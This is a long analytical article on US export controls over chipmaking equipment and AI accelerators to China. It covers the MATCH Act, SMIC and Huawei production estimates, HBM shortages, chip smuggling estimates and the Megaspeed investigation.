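In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, to make allied rules as strict as American ones. The early version had two main parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. One would have barred sales of certain "chokepoint" tools, including immersion DUV machines, to anyone in China. The other named five Chinese companies (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and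 YMTC) and would have set a presumption against licences for equipment, parts or servicing at any of their fabs. A company could no longer have avoided the rule by setting up a new subsidiary.

Allied governments would have had 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. After that, the United States would have imposed its own controls on their companies through the foreign direct product rule. ASML would find those controls hard to defy because its machines contain American parts, including the light sources that Cymer makes in San Diego.

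The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) allowed more time and left more to officials. Government departments would have 90 days to identify the chokepoint tools and the fabs that make advanced chips. Allies would have 240 days to act, with one possible extension of 60 days. When listing tools, officials would have to consider whether China or another country of concern already makes a comparable tool in high volume. This suggests a tool could come off the list once China had a good substitute. An ally that matched the American controls could have them lifted for its own exports, but the United States would have to reimpose them within 60 days if officials found that the ally had materially weakened its rules. The whole law would expire after five years.

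These waiting periods give buyers time to stockpile, as the House text acknowledges. ASML (2026) planned to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026, so a 30 per cent increase would bring shipments to about 169 in 2027. If a fifth of those went to China, Chinese fabs would get about 22 in 240 days. The real number could be higher, because Chinese customers buy no EUV machines and so probably take more than a fifth of the immersion machines.

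The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its chances had improved greatly. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century. The White House could still ask for changes, and both chambers still had to vote.

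Eastland also reports that negotiators had softened the rules on servicing. ASML and Tokyo Electron would need an American licence to maintain restricted machines, rather than being banned from doing so. Little would change in the fabs if BIS approved most applications, but refusing them would come close to the original ban. Either way, the licence requirement would give American officials a list of the machines and their locations.

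#### The case for the bill, and ASML's reply

Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that China "can't make their own chips" without these tools and probably won't be able to for years. If he meant that the bill alone would stop Chinese chipmaking, he overstated its effect, because Chinese fabs would keep the machines they have. A better argument is that China cannot expand advanced production quickly without ASML, so each year of continued sales adds machines that later rules cannot easily remove. The bill would also put American and allied companies under the same restrictions. Because it would be a law, a president could not trade the controls away in negotiations with China as easily as he could change a BIS rule.

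ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, replied in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML has a financial interest in making that argument. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that it could lose up to $9 billion in sales, which is most of its Chinese business. But the argument rests on a real mechanism. A fab manager who can buy an ASML machine has little reason to accept a slower Chinese one that breaks down more often. Without that choice, the manager has to use the Chinese machine and help its maker fix it. Toolmakers learn from customers' production lines much as foundries learn from large orders.

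China is already trying to replace foreign tools, which weakens ASML's argument. The country has funded lithography research since the 2000s, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. A ban would add to the existing pressure to replace foreign tools, but it is hard to know how much.

Whether a ban is worthwhile also depends on the tool. A ban could hold back Chinese fabs considerably for several years if Chinese companies make nothing nearly as good. If they already do, it denies the fabs very little and shifts sales from foreign toolmakers to Chinese ones. On that reasoning, Congress was probably right to drop the proposed countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools while keeping the one on immersion lithography.

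Allied governments may resist. On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government's focus was on "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed". ChinaTalk cites a precedent from 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European subsidiaries of American companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. According to ChinaTalk, the MATCH Act is less likely to cause a similar break with allies, because the talks have gone on for years and the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy security. But the threat to cut ASML off from American parts works only if the United States is prepared to carry it out, and doing so would also stop ASML from supplying the machines that TSMC, Samsung and Intel are waiting for.

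### What Chinese toolmakers can already do

Chinese toolmakers are strongest in etching and deposition. According to ChinaTalk, their technology in both is at or near the level that advanced chips require, although their machines may process fewer wafers an hour and they could not quickly replace every foreign machine. They are further behind in inspection and furthest behind in lithography.

*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use. The planned output is about five machines a year, compared with the 130 that ASML ships, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

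Five machines could still be useful if they worked well. A mature ASML model might expose 250 wafers an hour and run 80 per cent of the time, which gives 144,000 exposures a month. If a 7-nanometre wafer made without EUV needs 50 exposures, one such machine could support about 2,900 wafers a month and five about 14,400. If a first-generation Chinese machine managed 100 wafers an hour and ran half the time, five would support only 3,600. The Chinese figures are guesses, since nobody outside China has verified the machine's performance, but they show that speed and reliability matter as much as the number of machines built.

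Alignment could be a worse problem than speed for China's first immersion machines. A machine that can't place each pass within a few nanometres of the last is no use for 7-nanometre multi-patterning, however many wafers it exposes. It could still print older chips, and its most useful effect may be to free ASML machines for advanced work.

### The EUV prototypes

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine early that year, with help from former ASML engineers. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and no independent engineer has publicly tested the machine. In August 2026, James still described it as a prototype that had made no chips.

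ASML's customers took about twelve years to get from its first prototypes to volume production. The Shenzhen team may be faster because it knows that the method works, has people who have done it before and can take parts from second-hand machines. But China could meet the 2028 target without having an EUV industry that year, because making "working chips" is much easier than building a machine that a foundry can run all day at a profit.

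In October 2026, Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024 with roots in a laboratory at Tsinghua University, showed a prototype EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The company says that 90 per cent of the components are Chinese and estimates that it needs three to five years to bring the source to market. The other 10 per cent could include the parts that are hardest to replace.

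ASML's light sources reached the 250-watt class in 2018 and 2019, and a machine of that generation exposed roughly 125 wafers an hour. Each wafer needs a fixed dose of light, so a 15-watt source would take about seventeen times as long to deliver it. Based on power alone, the same machine would expose about 8 wafers an hour with that source. The rate could perhaps be twice that, because loading and aligning a wafer would take no longer than before. ASML's newest standard EUV machine exposes 220 wafers an hour.

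#### Why a light source is not a scanner

The light source is only one part of a scanner, the complete machine that prints the pattern. EUV light has to bounce off about eleven mirrors, including the patterned mask, before it reaches the wafer. Even a very good mirror reflects only about 70 per cent of the light, so roughly 2 per cent is left at the end (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02). Of Langdao Silex's 15 watts, about 0.3 would reach the wafer. The mirrors also have to be smooth to within a fraction of a nanometre.

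The wafer and the mask then have to move through a vacuum at high speed while staying aligned to about a nanometre. The machine needs sensors and software to correct for heat and vibration, and the fab needs masks without defects and a light-sensitive coating that responds to EUV. All of this has to work together for weeks with few interruptions. Langdao Silex has a weak light source and no scanner.

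South Korean experts cited in Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can develop a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, who studies EUV at Hanyang University, suggests that China's announcements of progress may be meant to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points to pressure on state-funded projects to show results. Ahn also recalls that China announced a DUV machine a few years ago, and says he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

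Chinese chipmakers' purchases support these experts' view of the present gap. The chipmakers know the domestic machines better than anyone abroad, and their government is pressing them to buy Chinese, yet they are still on course to spend about €9 billion with ASML in 2026. The experts could still be too pessimistic, since South Korea's chip industry competes with China's and many outsiders did not expect SMIC to reach 7 nanometres without EUV.

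## How many AI chips can China make for itself?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026. Together these chips will have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of those Nvidia makes that year. Huawei's output depends on how many working dies SMIC can produce without EUV machines and on how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) Huawei can obtain. Memory is probably the tighter limit for Huawei, though perhaps not for its smaller Chinese rivals.

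### Making 7-nanometre chips without EUV

SMIC relies on multi-patterning because immersion DUV machines cannot print the densest layers of a 7-nanometre chip in one pass. A fab can print every second line of such a layer, etch it, coat the wafer again and print the missing lines in the gaps. Or it can print ridges, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the ridges. Each ridge leaves two thin walls of film, so the pattern becomes twice as dense, and another round doubles the density again. The walls form only long parallel lines, so the fab needs more exposures to cut them into the shapes of a circuit.

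All this takes up machine time that could go to other wafers. According to *华为43%，寒武11%*, a July 2026 column on the Chinese business site TMTPost, SMIC takes two to three times as long as TSMC to process a wafer. The column gives few sources, and some of its other numbers conflict with each other.

The extra steps also cost money. Industry sources told the Financial Times that SMIC charged 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC for 5- and 7-nanometre chips, and that fewer than a third of its dies worked. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* repeated these figures in August 2026, but they appear to date from 2024. The TMTPost columnist puts the 2025 yield at just over 50 per cent. Neither yield is very informative without the die size.

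Epoch AI gives an example that allows for size. If 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, SMIC has about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The yield formula then gives these results for Huawei's AI dies:

| | Ascend 910C (2025) | Ascend 950 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die | 665 mm² | about 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | about 80 | about 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
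| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |

The 70 per cent is an assumption, but it shows why Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950. A wafer of them contains more than twice the area of working silicon than a wafer of the larger ones. Even so, with a 45 per cent price premium, a working 950 die would cost nearly three times as much as one from a fab with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, and a working 910C die about four times as much.

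SMIC's newest process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres before the end of the decade.

### How many advanced wafers?

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public estimate of SMIC's capacity in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published by SemiAnalysis. They put it at 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these numbers conservative. The TMTPost columnist gives a target of 70,000 for the end of 2026. According to a Taiwanese newspaper report relayed in TrendForce's *SMIC 1H25 Net Profit Rises 35.6%* (2025), SMIC would double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026, which would mean 90,000 if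 it started from 45,000. That figure, the highest of these, is little more than half of what TSMC makes at 3 nanometres alone.

Besides SMIC, Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has reportedly started making 7-nanometre chips and could reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Huawei is also building its own fabs. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, the fourth most of any company in the world. If Huawei's fabs are already producing advanced chips, a count based on SMIC alone is too low.

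### From wafers to accelerators

SMIC also makes phone processors on its advanced lines, and Patel and colleagues assume that Ascend dies need at most 20,000 wafers a month. The calculation below assigns all 20,000 to the Ascend 950, which has two dies in each package. It also assumes that 75 per cent of packages work, the rate industry sources gave the Center for Strategic and International Studies for the 910C, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

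| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year | 20,000 × 12 | 240,000 |
| Dies | × 143 | 34.3 million |
| Working dies | × 35% | 12 million |
| Pairs of dies | ÷ 2 | 6 million |
| Working accelerators | × 75% | 4.5 million |
| In H100-equivalents | × 0.505 | 2.3 million |

The last step is to weight each chip by its arithmetic speed. A 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H100, so it counts as about half an H100. By this measure the 950 is weaker than the 910C, which counts as about 0.8 of an H100 in Epoch AI's totals.

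Epoch estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. With enough memory, SMIC's wafers would therefore let Huawei make about a tenth as much computing power as Nvidia. The result is sensitive to yield, since the same wafers would give 2.6 million accelerators at a 20 per cent yield and 6.4 million at 50 per cent.

The TMTPost column's estimate is much lower, at 2.6 million accelerators a year for all Chinese designers from 70,000 wafers a month. That is about three per wafer, whereas even the old 910C would give five at a yield of 18 per cent. Perhaps most of the wafers are used for phone chips, but the column doesn't explain the low figure. It also gives Huawei's share as 43 per cent, but the 15,000 wafers it assigns to Huawei are 21 per cent of the 70,000.

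### Memory is a second ceiling

The 950DT, the version of the new chip with HBM, needs four stacks of it. Making 4.5 million 950DTs would take 18 million stacks, and China can make only a small fraction of that. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, to make about 2 million in 2026.

Huawei has relied mostly on foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory so far. Chinese firms acquired about 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million from Samsung, largely before the US controls of December 2024 took effect. Huawei's 910C chip uses eight, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of the stockpile went to Huawei, and that Huawei will use up its share in 2026.

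Epoch built its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support. The H100-equivalents here apply the weights above:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
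| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Foreign memory therefore supports more than 40 per cent of the computing power. The smuggling estimate is very speculative because Epoch infers it from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors that allegedly sold restricted memory to China.

The 950PR makes a large difference to Epoch's total. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for the leading models. But by early 2026 Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR, which probably uses slower memory. Epoch infers this from the chip's memory bandwidth, which is half that of the 910C, and from a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. Huawei calls the memory HBM but hasn't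 said who makes it. Without the 950PR, Epoch's total would be 750,000, so Patel and colleagues may have been roughly right about how many chips Huawei could make with the HBM it had, but underestimated what it could do with other memory.

Both analyses date the start of serious HBM production in China to 2026, and even that may be early. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, published in November, found that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT plans limited production of HBM3E, the type that brings in most HBM revenue worldwide, by the end of the year. Two unnamed people cited in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* said that only 20 to 30 per cent of its output is usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. One of them said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation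 in tests. Epoch's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM would require almost a million usable stacks, which looks optimistic if these reports are right.

### Which limit binds first?

At the yields used above, Epoch's 1.5 million Ascends would take about 11,500 wafers a month even if SMIC made every die. That is about 22 per cent of SMIC's average advanced capacity in 2026, taking the midpoint between 45,000 and 60,000 wafers a month. At half those yields, the share would be 44 per cent. Huawei should therefore be able to get enough dies for the HBM it has, so more wafers would not help it make many more chips that need HBM.

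This argument doesn't cover the 950PR, whose production could be limited by wafers, packaging or demand for a chip suited to only part of the work. Epoch also accepts that logic or packaging might be the tighter limit, in which case its forecasts for domestic production are too high.

Smaller designers are in a different position because Huawei comes first at SMIC. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) regard the foundry's limited capacity as a more immediate problem for China than chip design. The TMTPost columnist estimates that Chinese designers want 4.2 million accelerators a year. An industry source in the column says that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, ordered chips from the small designer Iluvatar CoreX partly because Huawei could not deliver.

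The US foundry rule of November 2026 could increase demand for SMIC's wafers. Patel and colleagues pointed out that SMIC could give more capacity to AI chips because TSMC was making phone processors for Xiaomi and Oppo. If Xiaomi and Oppo lose access to TSMC, they will have to compete with AI designers for SMIC's capacity.

#### Prices and order books

Chip prices also suggest a shortage. The Standard, citing Reuters, reported that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent as memory became more expensive. Chinese chipmakers have been buying HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more.

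SMIC's price rises are weaker evidence because, according to Tom's Hardware, most of the wafers involved were for older nodes. SMIC raised prices by about 10 per cent in December 2025 and again for the third quarter of 2026, and was using 93.7 per cent of its capacity in the second quarter. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the extra demand mainly to chips that support AI processors, such as power-management parts. In November he said the industry expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

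Huawei estimates that its Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, but it has not published figures. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, also said the company had no plans for large exports because it could not meet demand at home, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

### A faster roadmap and bigger clusters

In September 2026, Huawei announced that the next Ascend generation, the 960, would arrive three quarters early and double the performance of the 950, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). The early version, the 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027. The 960PR follows in the third quarter, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Huawei plans the 970 for 2028 and the 980 for 2029.

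Faster chips won't necessarily increase total computing power. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on the same N+3 process as the 950, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. If Huawei doubles a chip's speed by doubling its silicon, it gets half as many chips from the same wafers. Huawei admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

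Huawei eventually hopes to get around SMIC's low transistor density by stacking two layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is already doing this with phone processors, which are small and run fairly cool. If 70 per cent of phone dies worked, both dies would work in about half of all pairs. For dies of 800 square millimetres with the same defect density, both would work in between 1 and 2 per cent of pairs. Huawei does not plan to use the method in an Ascend AI chip until 2030.

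In the meantime, Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 910Cs across 16 racks and has about as much computing power as 300 H100s. A single rack of 72 Nvidia B200s has about as much as 165 H100s. Huawei says customers have installed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C. If each has 384 chips, that is more than 384,000 chips in total, nearly half of Epoch's estimate of Ascend production in 2025.

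The newer Atlas 950 system can link 8,192 chips, but it cannot give every pair a full-speed connection. Traffic between distant chips passes through several shared links, where other traffic can delay it. The system works best if software keeps most communication between neighbours. Huawei hasn't published the measurements an outsider would need to tell how well this works. These clusters let developers run models that would not fit on a few Ascends, but they use up scarce chips faster.

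Chinese customers are buying the domestic chips they can get. A June 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 Chinese technology executives found that their firms planned to spend 46 per cent of their accelerator budgets on domestic chips over the next year, up from 30 per cent. TMTPost puts ByteDance's 2026 budget for domestic chips at 45 billion yuan (about $6.7 billion), nearly all of it for Cambricon and Huawei.

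### Training models or running them?

Chinese developers seem to use domestic chips mainly to run models they have already trained. No one publishes a full breakdown, but half of Huawei's expected 2026 output is the 950PR, which Huawei designed for the first stage of answering a request. In that stage, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory. Fast memory matters more in the second stage, when a chip generates the answer one small piece at a time and reads the model's weights again for each piece. Huawei reserves its scarce HBM for the DT chips, which are better suited to generating answers and to training.

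Training a large model is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and a software or network problem can stop all of them. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not get a training run to finish. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek also used mostly Western chips to run its models.

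Huawei's software could improve quickly. Chinese developers have few alternatives, so they have good reason to find and help fix its faults, much as large American customers have done for Nvidia. The 950 also supports a programming style closer to Nvidia's. But Epoch considers Huawei's software years behind and finds that Chinese AI companies choose Nvidia when they can.

### A lasting deficit or a closing gap?

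Epoch's forecast is the strongest argument that China's chip deficit will last. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM and made no chips with slower memory, its output in 2026 would be about 1/200 of Nvidia's. Epoch expects CXMT to process 100,000 HBM wafers a month by 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Huawei could then make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s a year, but Nvidia would still make about 100 times as much.

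The ratio improves so slowly because two trends partly offset each other. Between 2026 and 2028, Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM shrinks from 73 times to 11 times, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. More smuggling would make little difference. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied it in 2028, which Epoch considers implausible, it would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

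Ma presents the opposite view in the state-run Global Times, quoting Xiang Ligang, head of a Beijing technology institute. Xiang says the gap with the international frontier "is no longer wide" and expects much greater breakthroughs within three years. He points to progress across the whole supply chain, including Huawei's designs and Chinese lithography machines. Ma also cites SMIC's record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion and a 111 per cent rise in China's chip exports. These figures are poor measures of AI chip production, since much of SMIC's growth came from power-management, memory and controller chips.

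Epoch's own figures better support the view that the gap is closing. Memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic when a model is writing answers, and by that measure Huawei's output with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch, in which China greatly expands its memory production, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, at least thirteen times its expected output in 2026.

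Even that would be only 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but between half and about four-fifths of Nvidia's worldwide output in 2026. Huawei could therefore remain far behind Nvidia and still supply Chinese developers with enough chips to run today's models on a very large scale. The developers would be at a much greater disadvantage in training new frontier models if those models keep requiring more compute each year.

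## How much foreign computing power still reaches Chinese developers?

Foreign chips provided about two-thirds of the computing power available to Chinese developers in early 2026, going by the estimates in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Chinese companies bought some of these chips legally, got others from smugglers and rented the largest share in data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's figures are in H100-equivalents:

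| Source | Central estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The range for legal imports is narrow because Nvidia and AMD publish their revenue. Smuggled chips and rented computing are harder to estimate, because smugglers publish no figures and the four big American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much they rent to Chinese customers. A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from the computing power needed to train and run Chinese models, and also arrived at 2.8 million. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, since ChinaTalk admits that the second method involved more guesswork and that both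 estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Even the Chinese-designed chips are partly foreign, because many of Huawei's contain dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule stopped sales of the H800. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed, but its memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for an H100. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100s in ChinaTalk's total. Measured by memory bandwidth, which often matters more when a model is writing answers, the same chips equal about 1.8 million H100s. Legal sales have therefore done much more to help Chinese companies run models than the table suggests.

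In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring an export licence for the H20, with no grace period for existing orders. Nvidia had no other buyers for the chip and wrote down $4.5 billion of inventory, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025).

The administration reversed the decision in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a deal on Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China. But the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip, and sales did not resume, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

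In December 2025 President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. An H200 does as much arithmetic as six or seven H20s. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is about the same as the H100's, far above the export limit.

In January 2026, BIS began considering applications to export the H200 and similar chips to China. ServerNews, a Russian trade site, lists the main conditions. Exporters must show that the sales do not come at the expense of American buyers. Chinese customers must adopt procedures to comply with the export rules, and the chips must undergo independent testing in the United States. Bringing the chips into the country also lets the government collect its share through the 25 per cent tariff on advanced AI chips, since the US constitution forbids taxes on exports.

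King (2026) reports a cap of 75,000 chips per customer in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* If fourteen customers each bought the maximum, their combined computing power would about equal ChinaTalk's estimate of what Chinese companies rent abroad.

Few H200 chips seem to have reached China. Officials said in July 2026 that exports had been minimal. China has in effect blocked imports of the chip to make companies buy domestic ones, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Many H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong, so the number in China could rise quickly if the Chinese government let them in.

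### Nvidia's argument, and the money

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that the United States gains from selling chips to China. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure, according to SHINE's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent in about four years, and that the controls had given Chinese rivals the motivation and state support to develop faster. He expected the market to be worth $50 billion in 2026 and wanted the United States to get the resulting tax revenue and jobs.

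The fall in Nvidia's market share is weak evidence for Huang's case. The rules barred Nvidia from selling its best chips, so it would have lost customers even if Chinese chips had not improved. China's refusal of the H200 is a bigger problem for his argument, because offering chips can't keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia if their government won't let them buy those chips. Huang could reply that China would be less determined to replace Nvidia if the controls had never existed, but nobody can test that.

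Nvidia also lobbied to sell China the B30A, a chip from its newer Blackwell generation. Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) argued against the sale in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*. The B30A would reportedly deliver half the performance of the flagship B300 at half the price, so a buyer could match a B300 with two B30As. Limiting the speed of each chip would therefore achieve little without also limiting the quantity sold. Blackwell sales to China remain barred.

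The revenue share gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. If Huang was right about the size of the market, a 25 per cent share would be worth up to $12.5 billion a year. The effect of this money is hard to separate from the effects of the trade talks and Nvidia's lobbying, since all three favoured looser rules in 2025.

### Estimates of smuggling

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a policy institute in Washington, made an early estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90 per cent range of about 20,000 to 800,000 (CNAS, 2025). They drew on news reports and on 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but the researchers warned that the listings were probably unreliable.

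Epoch AI has since estimated the total through 2025 in two ways. It began with about 282,000 H100-equivalents alleged in indictments and press investigations to have left legitimate supply chains. It reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling.

The detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that investigators find, is largely a guess. Epoch uses a median of 25 per cent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10 to 80 per cent. If investigators had confirmed that 200,000 smuggled H100-equivalents reached China, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at 10 per cent.

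Epoch's other method multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each sells in a year. It gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method. Averaging the simulated results gives 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is proportionally narrower than either method's own range because averaging cancels some of the errors. But the full narrowing is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent, and some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

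Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the computing power in the known allegations. In the larger one, the US Justice Department accuses employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in hardware. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of it to China, though Epoch reads other passages as implying that at least half went there. Estimates of smuggling depend heavily on single discoveries. When this case became public, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

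Most other prosecutions are far smaller. A plea deal in the case of the company Hao Global, for example, covers 1,776 H100s. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, used trade records to identify 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million in total, about 0.5 per cent of the amount in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS thinks this count is almost certainly too low.

### The Megaspeed investigation

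The other large case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and formerly a major Nvidia customer. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs for at least $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reporting quoted by Epoch. Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites. American investigators are looking into whether Megaspeed sent chips to China. The missing 50,000 could also be in storage or at other sites, and the low end of Epoch's estimate of how many reached China is zero.

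Megaspeed also rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. The main allegation is that chips may have been moved to China, which would have been illegal even when such rentals were generally allowed.

ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) summarises the account that the Commerce and Justice departments gave in a joint statement. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, when Commerce agents and Singaporean police inspected the company. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, and Malaysia is investigating whether anyone re-exported them.

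Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls.

The investigation began in 2024, but Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, along with six companies linked to it in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly about the delay, saying that four departments had wanted the listing for months but that "commerce has the pen", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*. Axios reported that he had also confronted Lutnick at a White House meeting, which Commerce denies. Business Standard's *Explained* gives the official reason for the listing as the risk of diversion, which is easier to establish than diversion itself.

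#### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

In early November 2026, news organisations reported that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder, and that American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the spying claim "groundless". According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, officials disagreed about the evidence, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not reached a conclusion. Megaspeed says Alice Huang left the company in August 2025.

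Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation on 8 November and said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised company secrets or national security, according to Beebom's *NVIDIA President Jensen Huang Resigns, Board Names Interim CEO* (2026). Jensen Huang promised to cooperate and resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him eleven days later, on the day Commerce listed Megaspeed. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* attributes his return to pressure from Trump.

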